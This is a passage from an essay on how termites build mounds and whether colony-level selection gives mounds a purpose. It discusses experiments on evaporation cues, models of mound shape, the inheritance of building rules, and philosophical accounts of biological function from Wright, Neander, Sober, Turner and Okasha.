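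The edge of the disc was almost flat to a termite walking over it, so curvature does not explain the building there. But damp clay met dry plastic at that edge, and water evaporates quickly where the two meet. The researchers concluded that termites respond to evaporation, and that curvature matters because it affects how fast a surface dries.

A round droplet of water shows why. If the droplet has radius *R* and the air around it is still, the humidity at a distance *r* from its centre is

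*h*(*r*) = *h*(far away) + [*h*(surface) − *h*(far away)] × *R*/*r*

At the surface, where *r* equals *R*, humidity therefore falls with distance at a rate of [*h*(surface) − *h*(far away)]/*R*. Evaporation is proportional to that rate, and so to the droplet's curvature, 1/*R*. A droplet with half the radius loses water twice as fast from each square millimetre. Facchini and colleagues calculate that a similar relation also holds for a clay pillar at the scale of a termite. In their dishes, humidity would have changed by between 10% and 100% over the length of a termite's body. Termites of this species can tell air at 75% humidity from air at 98%, so they could probably sense the difference.

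The team also tested the explanation without termites. They set up the same clay shapes but wetted them with a salt solution, which leaves a white crust where the water evaporates. The crust formed at the pillar tips, along the top of the wall and around the edge of the disc. These places closely matched where termites had dropped their pellets. Evaporation was strong along the whole top of the wall and only about 30% stronger at its corners, which may be why the termites' choices varied more on the wall.

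These results seem to contradict those from Namibia, because *Coptotermes* dropped soil on bumps while *Macrotermes* was busiest in hollows. Facchini and colleagues think that the Namibian experiment mostly recorded digging. In their own dishes, the termites that dug did so at the foot of the wall, in the concave corner. *Excavation and aggregation as organizing factors in de novo construction* supports this reading. It tracked large workers of two *Macrotermes* species and found that digging organised the early stages of building more than the accumulation of dropped soil did. This explanation is plausible, but it combines results from different genera, and none of these experiments showed that a *Macrotermes* worker drops its soil where evaporation is strongest.

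This evidence weakens the case for the cement pheromone but doesn't refute it. *Coptotermes* built reliably with sterilised pellets on fresh clay, so it can't need a chemical mark to choose where to start. Facchini and colleagues add that a newly dropped pellet is damp and gives off moisture. On a dry wall, it would attract more soil just as if it carried a pheromone, and an observer would find the two very hard to tell apart. Pheromones may still have other roles in building. Facchini and colleagues cite an older experiment, which found that a chemical from the queen of *Macrotermes subhyalinus* guides workers as they build the royal chamber.

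For the thesis about colony-level selection, it matters little which cue the workers follow. *A growth model driven by curvature reproduces geometric features* models the nests that some termites build in trees. The model needs only a stimulus that varies with the curvature of the surface, whether that is humidity or a pheromone. When Facchini and colleagues ran it on scans of their own clay shapes, it added material in roughly the places where the termites had. Selection could likewise favour colonies for where their workers put soil, whatever the workers were sensing.

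### From pillars to whole mounds

Korb, a biologist who had spent years measuring the mounds of *Macrotermes bellicosus* in Ivory Coast, published the review *Thermoregulation and ventilation of termite mounds* in 2003. It reported that no model yet explained the large features of mounds. Existing models could produce pillars, walls and a royal chamber, but nobody had tried to explain how a mound comes to suit its climate.

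Ocko, Heyde and Mahadevan (2019) proposed a model of the whole mound's shape, which their university's engineering school, Harvard SEAS, describes in *How termite mounds get their shape*. In the model, the daily rise and fall of the outside temperature heats and cools the mound, which makes air move through it. The air carries odours from the nest, both pheromones and gases such as carbon dioxide, and the odours also diffuse through the porous soil. Workers build where the odours reach them. The added soil changes how heat and air travel through the mound, so the next day's odours reach somewhat different places and workers build there instead.

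The physics in this cycle is the same for every colony, but Ocko and colleagues name two things that evolution could change: how fast a colony produces odour and how its workers respond to it when building. Suppose one colony's workers start building at a weaker concentration of odour than usual. Odour thins with distance from the nest, so these workers would build further out, and one would expect a larger mound even though no worker had inherited a preference for large mounds.

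If a single change in sensitivity alters the whole mound, because heat, air and soil are connected, one heritable difference may be enough, even though rare wall-thickening and shaft-widening workers may never meet in the same colony. But the same connection could hold evolution back, since selection could not easily improve one feature of the mound without disturbing others.

The model produces much of the range of mound shapes found in nature, from tall and narrow to small and compact. With a more detailed nest inside, it also produces regularly spaced floors, pillars and spiral ramps like those in scans of real mounds, as Heyde, Ocko and Mahadevan report in *Morphogenesis of termite mounds*. But producing the right shapes is weak evidence that termites follow the model's rules. Korb had already illustrated this problem with conflicting simulations of pillar building. One could produce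 smooth walls only if something also inhibited termites from building, while earlier ones had needed no inhibition. They probably differed because that one imitated a termite that builds with pellets of excrement, and the earlier ones imitated termites that build with soil and don't always leave a smooth surface. Korb suggested that crowding alone might have the same effect as inhibition in the soil-builders, because a worker that finds a pillar occupied puts its pellet down next to it.

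She recommends changing one important quantity both in the model and in the field and checking whether the results agree. Ocko and colleagues' model could be tested this way because it predicts how a mound should respond to different outside temperatures and odours. Until someone runs such tests, experiments support the link from a worker's rule to a pillar, but the link to the shape of an entire mound depends on a plausible model.

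### How building rules differ and descend

Building rules can evolve only if they vary and are inherited. Mizumoto and Bourguignon (2020), in *Modern termites inherited the potential of collective construction from their common ancestor*, argue that most termites share one ancient set of rules, and that species build different things because the numbers in those rules differ, which they call parameter tuning. One of their examples is an ant, *Messor sanctus*, whose workers create cemeteries by picking up dead nestmates where there are few and putting them down where there are many. Temperature and airflow change how readily the ants pick up and drop the bodies, so the same behaviour produces cemeteries of different shapes.

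Mizumoto and Bourguignon tested their idea on shelter tubes, covered passages of soil, wood and excrement that some termites build between pieces of wood. Many species live and feed inside a single log and don't need tubes, but if the rules are ancient and shared, these species should still be able to build them under unusual conditions. In the laboratory, some of them do so when they are starved or their nest is damaged, and another does so in very humid air. The two biologists found reports of tube-building in seven of the nine living families of termites. Using a family tree based on DNA, they calculated a 95.6% probability that the ability arose once, in the common ancestor.

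They call this calculation preliminary, and in it they assume that one group they found no information on cannot build tubes. The drywood termites, a large family, seem either to have lost the ability or never to show it. Another of their examples is evidence against extending the idea to everything termites build. Two species from one family share the same rules for digging tunnels, but a drywood termite that also tunnels follows different ones, so it may have evolved tunnelling separately. Even so, the shelter tubes are good evidence that termites inherit dispositions to build and can keep them for a very long time without using them. In the laboratory, log-dwelling species also tend to build tubes more slowly than habitual tube-builders do, and their tubes tend to hold together less well. This suggests that the termites themselves differ, not just their living conditions.

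Mound-building evolved independently in at least six lineages of Australian termites in the subfamily Nasutitermitinae, according to work that Mizumoto and Bourguignon cite. They propose that shared building rules made this easier, since a lineage needed only to change some of the settings. They do not claim that a species living in a log could build an entire mound in the right conditions. Six separate origins make it unlikely that mounds are a single historical accident that persisted. But they don't show that mounds were useful each time, because a trait that evolves easily might appear repeatedly even when it brings no great benefit.

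The two *Macrotermes* species of southern Kenya are a more direct example of an inherited difference. They live side by side, but *M. subhyalinus* builds mounds with open shafts and *M. michaelseni* builds closed mounds. *Termite mound architecture regulates nest temperature and correlates with species identities* measured 164 of their mounds and identified the fungus in each. At one grassland site, the researchers recorded temperatures in two open and two closed mounds, all between 1.2 and 1.4 metres high and all containing the same species of fungus. Climate and fungus therefore cannot easily explain why only one pair had open shafts. However, the study assigned each colony to a species by looking at its shafts, so it did not test the connection between species and shaft type but relied on earlier work for it.

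Fagundes, Ordonez and Yaghoobian (2020), in *How the thermal environment shapes the structure of termite mounds*, report that nobody has found a definite correlation between termite species and mound shape. The Kenyan mounds don't necessarily contradict this. A mound's outline can vary greatly within a species, while the presence or absence of open shafts seems more stable. Closed mounds of *M. michaelseni*, for example, range from simple cones to wide structures with many turrets.

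Differences between species are only indirect evidence, because selection works on differences between colonies of the same species. The Kenyan termites must have had an ancestor whose colonies varied, or their shafts could not have diverged. But it is much less clear whether colonies of a *Macrotermes* species differ today in heritable building rules. Mizumoto and Bourguignon mention an earlier simulation in which colonies built different patterns of shelter tubes because their workers differed in sensitivity to the cement pheromone. Real colonies did build different patterns, but the explanation depends on a chemical that may not exist, and the simulation could not show whether daughter colonies resemble their parent colonies.

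The Kenyan study also found a reason why a daughter colony's mound might not resemble its mother's. A young *Macrotermes* colony usually picks up its fungus from its surroundings instead of receiving it from its parents. Three species of fungus grew in the Kenyan nests, and one of them grew only in the warmer ones. *M. subhyalinus* appears to adjust its mound to the fungus it has, building either large mounds that keep the nest cool or very small ones, some barely above the ground, that keep it warm. A mother and a daughter colony with identical building rules could therefore have quite different mounds if they picked up different fungi. A study of how far mound form is inherited would have to allow for this.

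### A way of responding

*Macrotermes* colonies also adjust their mounds to the weather. *The effects of temperature on the architecture and distribution of Macrotermes bellicosus* (Korb and Linsenmair, 1998) quantifies the difference between the species' ridged savannah mounds and its smooth forest domes in Comoé National Park, Ivory Coast. Korb and Linsenmair divided each mound's surface area by that of a smooth cone with the same height and width, so mounds with many ridges and turrets scored high.

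The same termite colonies can build both the forest and the savannah shape of mound. When the researchers cut down trees that shaded some of the forest mounds, the mounds became warmer, and over time the termites rebuilt them with more ridges, until they resembled savannah mounds. The two shapes therefore do not require two genetically different populations, each with its own fixed design. In the savannah, too, a small colony builds a thick-walled dome, then adds ridges and thinner walls as it grows.

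Selection therefore cannot simply have favoured one shape of mound over another. If a colony inherits anything relevant, it inherits a way of responding to temperature, building domes when it is low and ridges when it is high. Biologists call such a relation between conditions and outcomes a reaction norm. As an invented example of how selection could act on one, suppose that ten savannah colonies with ridged mounds leave 12 daughter colonies in total, and ten with domes leave 9. In the forest, ridged mounds lose too much heat, so ten colonies with ridges leave 6 daughters and ten with domes leave 8. Young queens and kings are equally likely to land in either habitat. A lineage that always builds ridges then averages 9 daughters for every ten colonies, and one that always builds domes averages 8.5. A lineage that builds ridges in the savannah and domes in the forest averages 10, so it replaces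 the other two.

The tree-cutting experiment doesn't establish that selection produced this response. In Ocko and colleagues' model, the outside temperature affects how air and odours move, so it can change a mound's shape without changing the workers' behaviour. The extra ridges might therefore result from physics alone. The same doubt applies to leaning spires. The biologist J. Scott Turner measured 303 mounds of *M. michaelseni* in Namibia, and Fagundes and colleagues report that the spires leaned north by about 19 degrees, towards the average position of the midday sun. Mounds in the shade of trees stood straighter. The lean may be an adaptation to sunlight, or termites may simply build faster on the side warmed by the sun.

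Korb reports that carbon dioxide in the nests of the rebuilt forest mounds fell as the mounds gained surface area. Physics alone would not lead us to expect this improvement, because if the ridges were just a mechanical effect of warmth, they could as easily have made the air worse. A single case might be luck, but it gives some reason to think that selection has adjusted the workers' dispositions so that the physics benefits the colony.

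### Warmth, air and offspring

The remaining question is whether a better mound leads to more daughter colonies. The obvious link to check is the fungus, which the termites can't live without. It grows best at about 30°C, in very humid air with little carbon dioxide. In the large savannah mounds that Korb describes, the nest stays near 30°C all year and varies by less than 2°C, although the air outside varies by about 35°C. She and Linsenmair compared occupied mounds with intact abandoned ones and found that the structure alone keeps the temperature steady, while the outside air sets a minimum. The termites and fungus must supply the rest of the heat through their metabolism.

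In the forest this is not quite enough, and nests there average 28°C. Thicker walls would keep in more heat but also more carbon dioxide, because *M. bellicosus* mounds have no open shafts, and carbon dioxide slows the fungus. The fungus then supplies less food and, more importantly according to Korb, less heat. The forest domes appear to be a compromise that leaves the nest both cooler and stuffier than is ideal for the fungus. In dense forest no compromise may work, which would explain why Korb and Linsenmair found mounds only in the more open parts of the forest. Even there, they counted at most 6.5 live mounds per hectare, compared with up to 22.7 in the savannah.

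Korb doubts that forest colonies leave out ridges simply because ridges would do nothing there, and that their nests are cool merely because they are poorly ventilated. The ridges of a savannah mound ventilate it only when the sun heats them well above the temperature of the nest, which rarely happens in the forest. But the termites could improve their air supply by building several large turrets, as the same species does elsewhere in Ivory Coast, and in this forest they don't. Forest mounds of every size also have a small surface, even though a mound can have a large surface without ridges. And thick layers of earth separate the forest nests from their turrets, while in savannah mounds the ridges start right beside the fungus gardens. All of this makes sense if the colony needs to keep its heat.

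The Kenyan mounds show a similar conflict in *M. subhyalinus*, a species that leaves its shafts open. Large mounds had consistently cool nests and small ones had warm nests, but a small mound can't ventilate a large colony. A colony whose fungus needs warmth therefore seems unable to grow beyond a certain size, because a mound big enough to supply its air would chill the fungus.

These conditions should affect reproduction, and some evidence suggests they do. Korb reports that *M. bellicosus* colonies in the forest have lower lifetime reproductive success than colonies in the savannah, based on a field study she and Linsenmair published in 1999. This is the closest evidence in this body of work to a measured link between mounds and offspring, and it fits her account that cool nests slow the fungus and colonies then produce fewer young.

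This comparison doesn't measure selection on mounds, though, because the colonies live in different places, and forest and savannah may differ in food, predators and competitors as well as temperature. The Kenyan study describes the same finding as lower reproductive success of "compact mounds", which could lead a reader to think that domes are a bad design. In the invented example, every colony in the winning lineage follows the same rule, yet those with ridges leave 12 daughters for every ten colonies and those with domes leave 8. Ridges would be correlated with success in such a population, but no heritable difference would explain the correlation. The forest colonies would have done even worse if they had built ridges.

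None of these studies compares the reproduction of colonies with different mounds in the same habitat, or estimates the heritability of mound form, which is the share of the variation between colonies that comes from genetic differences. Calculating the between-colony part of Price's equation for any feature of a *Macrotermes* mound would require both. Without them, the evidence that selection shaped mounds is mostly how well mounds suit the colonies' needs. Biologists have the same kind of evidence for many other traits whose evolution nobody observed.

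Having a nest clearly matters enormously to termites. Oberst and colleagues note that ants and bees can survive for a while without one, but they expect exposed termites to dry out or be killed by predators. The effect of smaller differences, such as a slightly thicker wall or a slightly wider channel, is uncertain, and selection would have had to work with those smaller differences.

Some researchers have instead calculated what the best mound would look like. Fagundes and colleagues wrote a computer program that generated 60 mound shapes at random, calculated how well each would cool the nest, and combined and altered the best ones over many generations. They report that the resulting shapes share the main features of real *M. michaelseni* mounds. The details depend on the program's assumptions. When they left out the internal channels, the best mound was 1.5 times as high as it was wide,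 while real ones are about 0.9 times. They also defined the best mound as the one with the coolest nest. Korb's colonies in the Ivorian forest would do badly by that standard, because their difficulty is keeping warm. A match between a calculated shape and a real one supports the idea of adaptation only if the researchers have chosen the right thing to maximise.

### What bees and ants add

Researchers have much better evidence that colony traits respond to selection in honeybees and harvester ants, whose colonies are easier to breed or count than those of termites.

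The American geneticist Robert Page and his colleagues bred honeybees for the amount of pollen a colony stores in its combs. They measured the pollen in each hive, raised new queens from the hives with the most, and inseminated them with sperm from males of the same line. They bred a second line from the hives with the least. The programme ran for 42 generations, and the two lines soon stored very different amounts of pollen.

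A pollen store, like a mound, is the product of many workers rather than a trait of any one. Page's team selected colonies by the pollen in their combs, not by the behaviour of individual workers, but the workers' behaviour changed too. Workers of the high-pollen line began to forage at a younger age, were more likely to bring back pollen than nectar, and responded to weaker sugar solutions. Workers of both lines still differed when the researchers raised them together in one hive, so the differences had to be inherited rather than caused by the hive. Darwin had described the same kind of selection in cattle, where breeders who liked the meat of a slaughtered ox bred from its family.

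The experiment shows that colonies can have enough heritable variation for selection between them to change workers' behaviour. It can't show that nature selects this way, because the breeders chose to favour more pollen in one line and less in the other, and they selected far more strictly than a dry season would. Honeybee colonies left to themselves hoard less pollen than the first line and more than the second.

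The best evidence for colony-level selection in the wild comes from red harvester ants in the desert near the Arizona-New Mexico border. The biologist Deborah Gordon has followed roughly 300 colonies there since 1985, recording each year which have died and which are new. A colony has a single founding queen and lasts as long as she does, often 20 to 30 years. Gordon's group used DNA to match new colonies to the colonies their queens came from. This let them count each colony's daughter colonies, the number that colony-level selection depends on.

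The ants collect seeds, and they lose water whenever they are out in the sun. A forager waiting inside the nest is more likely to leave when she meets others coming back with food. No ant decides how many should go, so the colony's activity depends on how readily its ants respond to these meetings. In 2013 Gordon reported in *Nature* that some colonies cut back on foraging in dry conditions while others keep going, and that the ones that cut back tended to have more daughter colonies. They collected less food but lived just as long as the others.

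Here a collective behaviour that emerges from simple local responses correlates with success in producing daughter colonies, as the thesis about mounds requires. But colonies that forage less in dry weather might also have some other advantage. The evidence on inheritance is weaker still. Daughter colonies resembled their mothers in the conditions under which they foraged less, but Gordon said only that this sensitivity *may* pass from parent to offspring.

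To study *Macrotermes* in the same way, biologists would have to map the mounds in one habitat, measure their walls and channels, identify their fungi, and use DNA to find out which colonies descended from which. Because young colonies take years to produce winged offspring, biologists who began with newly founded ones could wait more than a decade to find out whether daughter colonies built mounds like their parents'.

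## Whether selection is the source of the purpose

If biologists did that study, they might find that *Macrotermes* colonies with better-ventilated mounds left more daughter colonies, and that the daughter colonies built similar mounds. The biologists would then know why termites build as they do, but some philosophers and at least one prominent termite biologist would deny that they had learned what a mound is for.

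The case for saying that they had learned it has five steps:

1. A termite mound is organised towards an outcome. Its channels and porous walls keep the air in the nest fit for the termites and their fungus.
2. No termite has that outcome in mind.
3. Workers have their building rules because past colonies with those rules got better air from their mounds and therefore left more daughter colonies.
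4. If a thing exists because of an effect that earlier things of its kind had, that effect is what it is for.
5. So better air is what the building rules, and the mounds they produce, are for.

The first two steps are fairly safe. The third is a claim about history, and the evidence for it has gaps. The fourth is that this history gives mound building a purpose, and no measurement of mounds could establish that.

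### Functions as selected effects

In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whichever of its consequences explains why the thing is there. *Function and Teleology* illustrates this with windscreen wipers. Wipers both remove water and squeak, but manufacturers fit them to remove water.

This is harder to apply to living things, because an effect comes after its cause. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, uses the example of zebras, whose stripes discourage biting flies from landing on them. A manufacturer can foresee what wipers will do, but nobody foresaw what stripes would do. The effect of stripes can still explain why zebras have them now, because it occurred in earlier generations. Stripes kept flies off earlier zebras, which then left more offspring that inherited the stripes.

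A trait's selected-effect function, as philosophers call it, is the effect that explains why selection kept the trait. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the best-known versions of the idea. Buller quotes a definition by Neander in which a trait's function is to do what earlier traits of its type did that increased the inclusive fitness of its bearer's ancestors and so caused selection of the underlying genotype. The definition fits termites even though no worker descends from another worker, because past workers helped the winged relatives from which today's workers descend.

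Neander and Millikan disagreed about what kind of definition this is. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), Neander defends it as an analysis of what biologists mean by "function". A sceptic could accept her analysis and still doubt that what biologists call functions are purposes. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan instead offers a theoretical definition, much as a chemist defines water by its composition rather than by how people use the word. Her definition is justified only if it explains things that other accounts of function can't.

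### Defects, side effects and luck

Selection explains how a mound can be defective. Suppose a poison makes workers plaster over the channels in their mound until the nest becomes stuffy. The mound is now defective, but a natural hummock of the same soil isn't, even if it is just as airless. The two could be physically identical, so the difference must lie in their history. A defective mound need not be unusual, because if the poison reached most colonies in a region, most mounds there would be defective. Garson, following Neander, treats the possibility of malfunction as one mark of a function in the full sense.

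A standard based on history can give odd results when conditions change. If a savannah's climate suddenly cooled, a mound might lose heat exactly as earlier mounds had and chill its colony to death, yet by the selected-effect standard it would be working properly.

According to Garson, the other mark of a function is that it differs from a side effect. Wind and rain can carry several hundred kilograms of soil a year from a large mound onto the ground around it. Suppose this makes the surrounding savannah more fertile. Grazing animals may benefit greatly, but enriching the soil is a function of the mound only if it helped to keep the building rules in existence.

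Selection could have favored mound building for enriching the soil only if richer soil gave the colonies that produced it an advantage over others. Suppose two colonies would leave 4 and 6 daughter colonies, and richer soil raises both numbers by a tenth, to 4.4 and 6.6. Their relative fitness is still 0.8 and 1.2, so selection is unchanged. If the extra plants grew only where a colony's own foragers could reach them, enriching the soil might become a function as well. Biologists would therefore need to know which colonies benefit, and by how much.

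George Williams made a similar distinction for groups in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). A group adaptation exists because it helped groups to survive or reproduce. A fortuitous group benefit also helps the group, but it is the combined effect of things that members do for other reasons. Soil that helps every colony in the area equally is a fortuitous benefit to the population of colonies. Williams also called adaptation an "onerous concept" and wanted biologists to attribute it to no higher level than the evidence demands. Clatterbuck (2018) quotes this rule in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*.

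Termite building passes this test more easily than the speed of Williams's herd of deer does, because a sterile worker has no offspring of its own to build for. But a colony can benefit from its mound by luck. A tall mound might keep some termites dry in a flood, but that is not part of the height's purpose unless floods affected which colonies left daughter colonies. Godfrey-Smith credits Wright with insisting on the same distinction between functions and lucky benefits in single organisms.

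Some philosophers don't think a trait's history should decide its function. *Rethinking Functions* describes a rival to the selected-effect account, the goal-contribution account, in which a trait's function is its regular contribution to an organism's biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. The two accounts usually agree about established kinds of mound but disagree about the first ventilated ones. Under the goal-contribution account, those mounds could have had a function as soon as they regularly helped their colonies, while under the selected-effect account, their ventilation was at first luck and became a function as the colonies that had it multiplied. The goal-contribution account is simpler to apply, but anyone who uses it still has to explain why reproduction is a goal of a termite colony and spreading soil isn't.

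### Two effects that always occur together

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that selection can't favour one of two traits over the other if they always occur together. The same problem arises for effects that always occur together. When a mound removes carbon dioxide from the nest, it also adds carbon dioxide to the air outside. Mounds that did one of these things well necessarily did the other well, and their colonies left more daughter colonies. It seems obvious that mounds are for clearing the nest and not for adding gas to the air outside, but Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini would deny that selection can make this so.

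Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs their argument. If selection favoured clearing the nest rather than adding gas to the air, then clearing the nest would have spread even if the two effects had occurred separately, and adding gas to the air would not. That claim can be true only if selection is a mind that distinguishes the effects, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours. They argue that selection is not a mind, and that there are no such laws because whether a trait helps an animal depends on too many details of its circumstances. They conclude that there is no fact about which of the two effects selection favoured.

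Part of Fodor's concern was that "select for" seems to be intensional, meaning that whether a claim using it is true depends on how the claim describes the outcome. "Want" also works this way. Someone can want to clear a nest of carbon dioxide without wanting to add any to the air outside, even if she can't do one without the other. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor finds a tension between Darwinism and theories that use such language.

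Causal claims can also depend on how one describes things, even when no mind is involved. Sober (2008) gives the example of a toy that sorts marbles, where the round marbles are also the only red ones. The toy selects for roundness rather than redness, because only shape determines which marbles get through. Fodor conceded this about the toy. Harnad, in *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, makes a similar comparison with a breeder, who can select for one of two linked traits and ignore the other. Reproductive success can likewise depend on only one of two linked traits.

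Sober says there is selection for a trait if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that scientists can tell causes from mere correlates. A person who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which is responsible by drinking whisky without ice, and then iced water without whisky. Sober replies that they can't accept this while rejecting selection for a trait, because saying that a trait was selected for is also a claim about causes. Biologists use the whisky drinker's method when two genes always occur together, disabling one, then the other, then both.

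An experimenter could in principle do the same with termites. She could seal two mounds and supply both nests with oxygen. In one nest she would put a chemical that absorbs carbon dioxide, which would keep the nest clear without releasing any of the gas outside. At the other mound she would release carbon dioxide outdoors and let it build up in the nest. If only the colony with the clear nest thrived, she would have evidence that colonies benefit from clearing the nest, rather than from adding carbon dioxide to the air outside. She would have tested only living termites, so she would have to infer that the same was true of their ancestors. There is still a fact about what benefited those ancestors, even if it is hard to discover.

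Sober also rejects the argument about laws. In a population with more males than females, where mating is random and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, selection favors producing daughters. This follows mathematically from a model by the biologist R. A. Fisher, and it supports claims about what would happen in other populations. If laws have to rest on observation, Fisher's result isn't a law, but it shows that such claims can be true without one. If laws can be mathematical, biology has laws of selection. Dependence on details doesn't rule out laws either, because the gravitational force on the Earth depends on every other body in the universe.

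Fodor later said that the book's main claim was only that there can be no general *theory* of what selection favours. That weaker claim would still allow mounds to have a purpose, because a particular effect could have caused particular colonies to succeed.

A smaller problem is that no experiment can establish that just one of a mound's effects is its function. Removing carbon dioxide leads to more fungus, then more food, then more winged offspring, and each of these effects helps cause the colony's success. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, considers it partly a matter of convention which of these effects biologists call "the" function. For mounds this is mostly harmless, because all the effects contribute to the same result, and a mound that lets carbon dioxide build up is failing whichever effect a biologist chooses.

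### Turner's homeostasis

J. Scott Turner, who measured the leaning mounds in Namibia, thinks the purpose comes from the living termites rather than from their ancestors' success. His theory rests on homeostasis, a word that biologists often use for any steadiness in a living thing but that Turner uses more strictly. A very large rock and an elephant may both stay warm on a cold night, but only the elephant's warmth is homeostasis, because the elephant produces heat to match what it loses while the rock just cools slowly. By this standard, Turner counts the steadiness of the termite nest's air but not of its temperature, because he thinks the nest is merely buffered against temperature changes.

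Turner compared nests under mounds of three size classes and found the same oxygen level in all of them, although larger colonies use more oxygen. The pressure of oxygen in these nests is about 2 kilopascals lower than outside, a difference of roughly a tenth. Turner attributes the equal levels to mound height, since larger colonies build taller mounds, which catch stronger winds. The 2025 review of mound climate gives the sun a larger role in ventilation, but Turner's argument depends only on some match between the mound and the colony's demand for oxygen.

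He also had a mound scraped away with a front-end loader, leaving the nest below intact. Within 90 days the worker termites had rebuilt the mound to its former shape, including the spire's lean towards the midday sun.

Turner doesn't think stigmergy can explain this by itself. Stigmergy is common among termites, but only a few genera of fungus-growers build mounds that ventilate a nest in this way. He concludes that homeostasis organises the building. Termites work to change surroundings they find uncomfortable. *Macrotermes* termites have to work especially hard because their fungus uses far more oxygen than they do and is packed into one place. Turner reports that when a colony starts another fungus garden away from the main nest, a small extra mound always goes with it.

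The comparison between species does show that stigmergy isn't enough. But by the same reasoning homeostasis isn't enough either, since Turner believes that all living things, including all termites, have it. He attributes the difference between species to the concentrated fungus, and he explains that concentration by evolution. The ancestors of *Macrotermes* probably kept their food in scattered stores, and over many generations the termites gathered those stores together, presumably to protect their fungus from competing fungi.

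Rebuilding a damaged structure looks like pursuing a goal. In 1977 the philosopher Ernest Nagel argued that a system is goal-directed if it can reach an endpoint by different routes and keeps heading there despite disturbances. Okasha thinks attempts to define goals through behaviour have failed. Such definitions struggle to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts, and they can't single out one endpoint as *the* goal. Turner's termites may have been restoring a shape, or the air in the nest, or neither. They might simply have applied the same building rules to the same nest under the same sun and wind, and so produced a similar mound.

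Behaviour can have a clear goal but a different function. Okasha discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which keep the light around them fairly constant by moving up and down through the day. Experimenters can use lamps to show that light matters, but the leading explanation of why plankton evolved this behaviour is that it protects them from predators. Similarly, if termites keep building until the air around them is still, still air might be the goal of their behaviour, while the behaviour's function is to keep the fungus growing.

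### A rival to selection or its product

In a modest version of Turner's theory, homeostasis is how a colony keeps its air breathable. Workers detect a disturbance and move soil until it stops. Colony-level selection could then explain why workers behave this way and why the nest settles at one oxygen level rather than another. All of Turner's observations fit this version, in which homeostasis is a mechanism that selection produced.

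Turner makes a stronger claim in *Homeostasis and Purposeful Evolution*, where he follows the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard in reversing the usual order of cause and effect. Most biologists would say that blood sugar is steady because insulin helps to regulate it, but Turner holds that the steadiness is the cause and the regulating mechanism is its effect. He believes that living things know, in a sense, what they are meant to be, and that evolution follows from their efforts to remain so. He even says the mound is as alive as the termites. The philosopher Adam Scarfe, who is broadly sympathetic, objected in a letter to *Inference* (2018) that the termites are alive and the mound is not. Turner's reply defends his reversal of cause and effect but doesn't answer the point about the mound.

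This stronger theory is a rival to selection. Turner supports it by arguing that Darwinism is circular, because he says biologists define well-adapted genes as those that selection favours and then say that selection favours them because they are well adapted. But a biologist can measure how well a mound removes carbon dioxide without knowing how many daughter colonies its builders have, so the claim that the two go together could turn out to be false. Dennett similarly points out that researchers can measure the sharpness of eagles' eyes without relying on any theory about selection.

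Turner also argues that heredity involves more than genes. A worker lives for a few weeks, while its mound can outlast the whole colony, so he regards the mound as a form of heritable memory. This describes the mound's role for later workers in the same colony reasonably well, but it fits less well between colonies, because the founders of a new colony leave the old mound behind. Even inheritance through soil wouldn't be an alternative to selection, because Price's equation requires daughters to resemble their mothers, by whatever means.

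The two theories lead to different predictions. If selection set the oxygen level, termites should tolerate worse air whenever this lets them leave more daughter colonies. Breeding for many generations from colonies with the stuffiest nests should also change the level, much as Robert Page's team changed how much pollen honeybees store. And if termites moved to a place where their usual level harmed them, they might keep maintaining it until selection changed their building rules. Turner's theory suggests that they would adjust to whatever now sustained them, and genetic changes would come later. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on termites. The forest colonies that added ridges when their mounds warmed up don't show which theory is right, because selection can favour a flexible response.

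Turner is right that selection needs living things that can already maintain themselves and reproduce, so it can't explain how the earliest of them arose. But homeostasis is common to all life, so it can't explain why *Macrotermes* builds a ventilated mound and most other termites don't. Turner accepts that some people might call homeostasis a "skyhook", Dennett's term for a source of design that no earlier process supports. Dennett contrasts skyhooks with "cranes", products of evolution that make further evolution easier. The modest version of homeostasis would be a crane, because termites that already moved soil in response to bad air would have needed only small changes in their building rules to produce better mounds.

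### Purpose without anyone who wants it

Even if selection accounts for every feature of the mound, it may explain only why mounds *seem* to have a purpose, because selection has no aims. Colonies with good mounds multiplied and others died out without anyone trying to bring this about.

Dennett would reply that free-floating rationales are real reasons. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, and this is the reason for the behaviour even though the chick doesn't need to know it. Human designers usually know what they want before they look for a way to get it, but Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, holds that evolution discovers means and ends together, by keeping whatever happens to be an improvement. He also sees no sharp line between really having aims and behaving as if one had them, so he wouldn't accept that a purpose must be either fully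 conscious or merely apparent.

Okasha is more cautious. He distinguishes functions, which belong to traits, from goals, which in evolutionary explanations belong to whole organisms. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. Biologists can treat an organism as if it had a goal only when it has what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall end, the organism's fitness. A biologist can say that a honeybee that eats another worker's eggs "wants" the colony to raise the queen's offspring instead, as long as everyone understands this as a claim about why the behaviour evolved, not about what the bee literally wants.

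Organisms can lose their unity of purpose. Okasha gives the example of a fruit fly species in which some males carry an X chromosome that prevents them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. These males have far fewer sperm, but the X chromosome benefits because all the remaining sperm carry it. Another of Okasha's examples is an ant infected with a liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and grips the tip with its jaws, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke must get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who tried to explain everything these animals do by a single goal would misunderstand them.

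In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's book of the same name, Wilson reports that Okasha regards a group as an agent only if it resembles a superorganism. This agrees with the formal case for treating a colony as a maximising agent, which is strongest for termite colonies with one breeding pair. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. People often have conflicting aims and are still agents, so a little conflict shouldn't disqualify a fly or a colony. But Okasha allows for minor conflict, and the objection mainly shows that a colony doesn't stop being a unit at any exact point.

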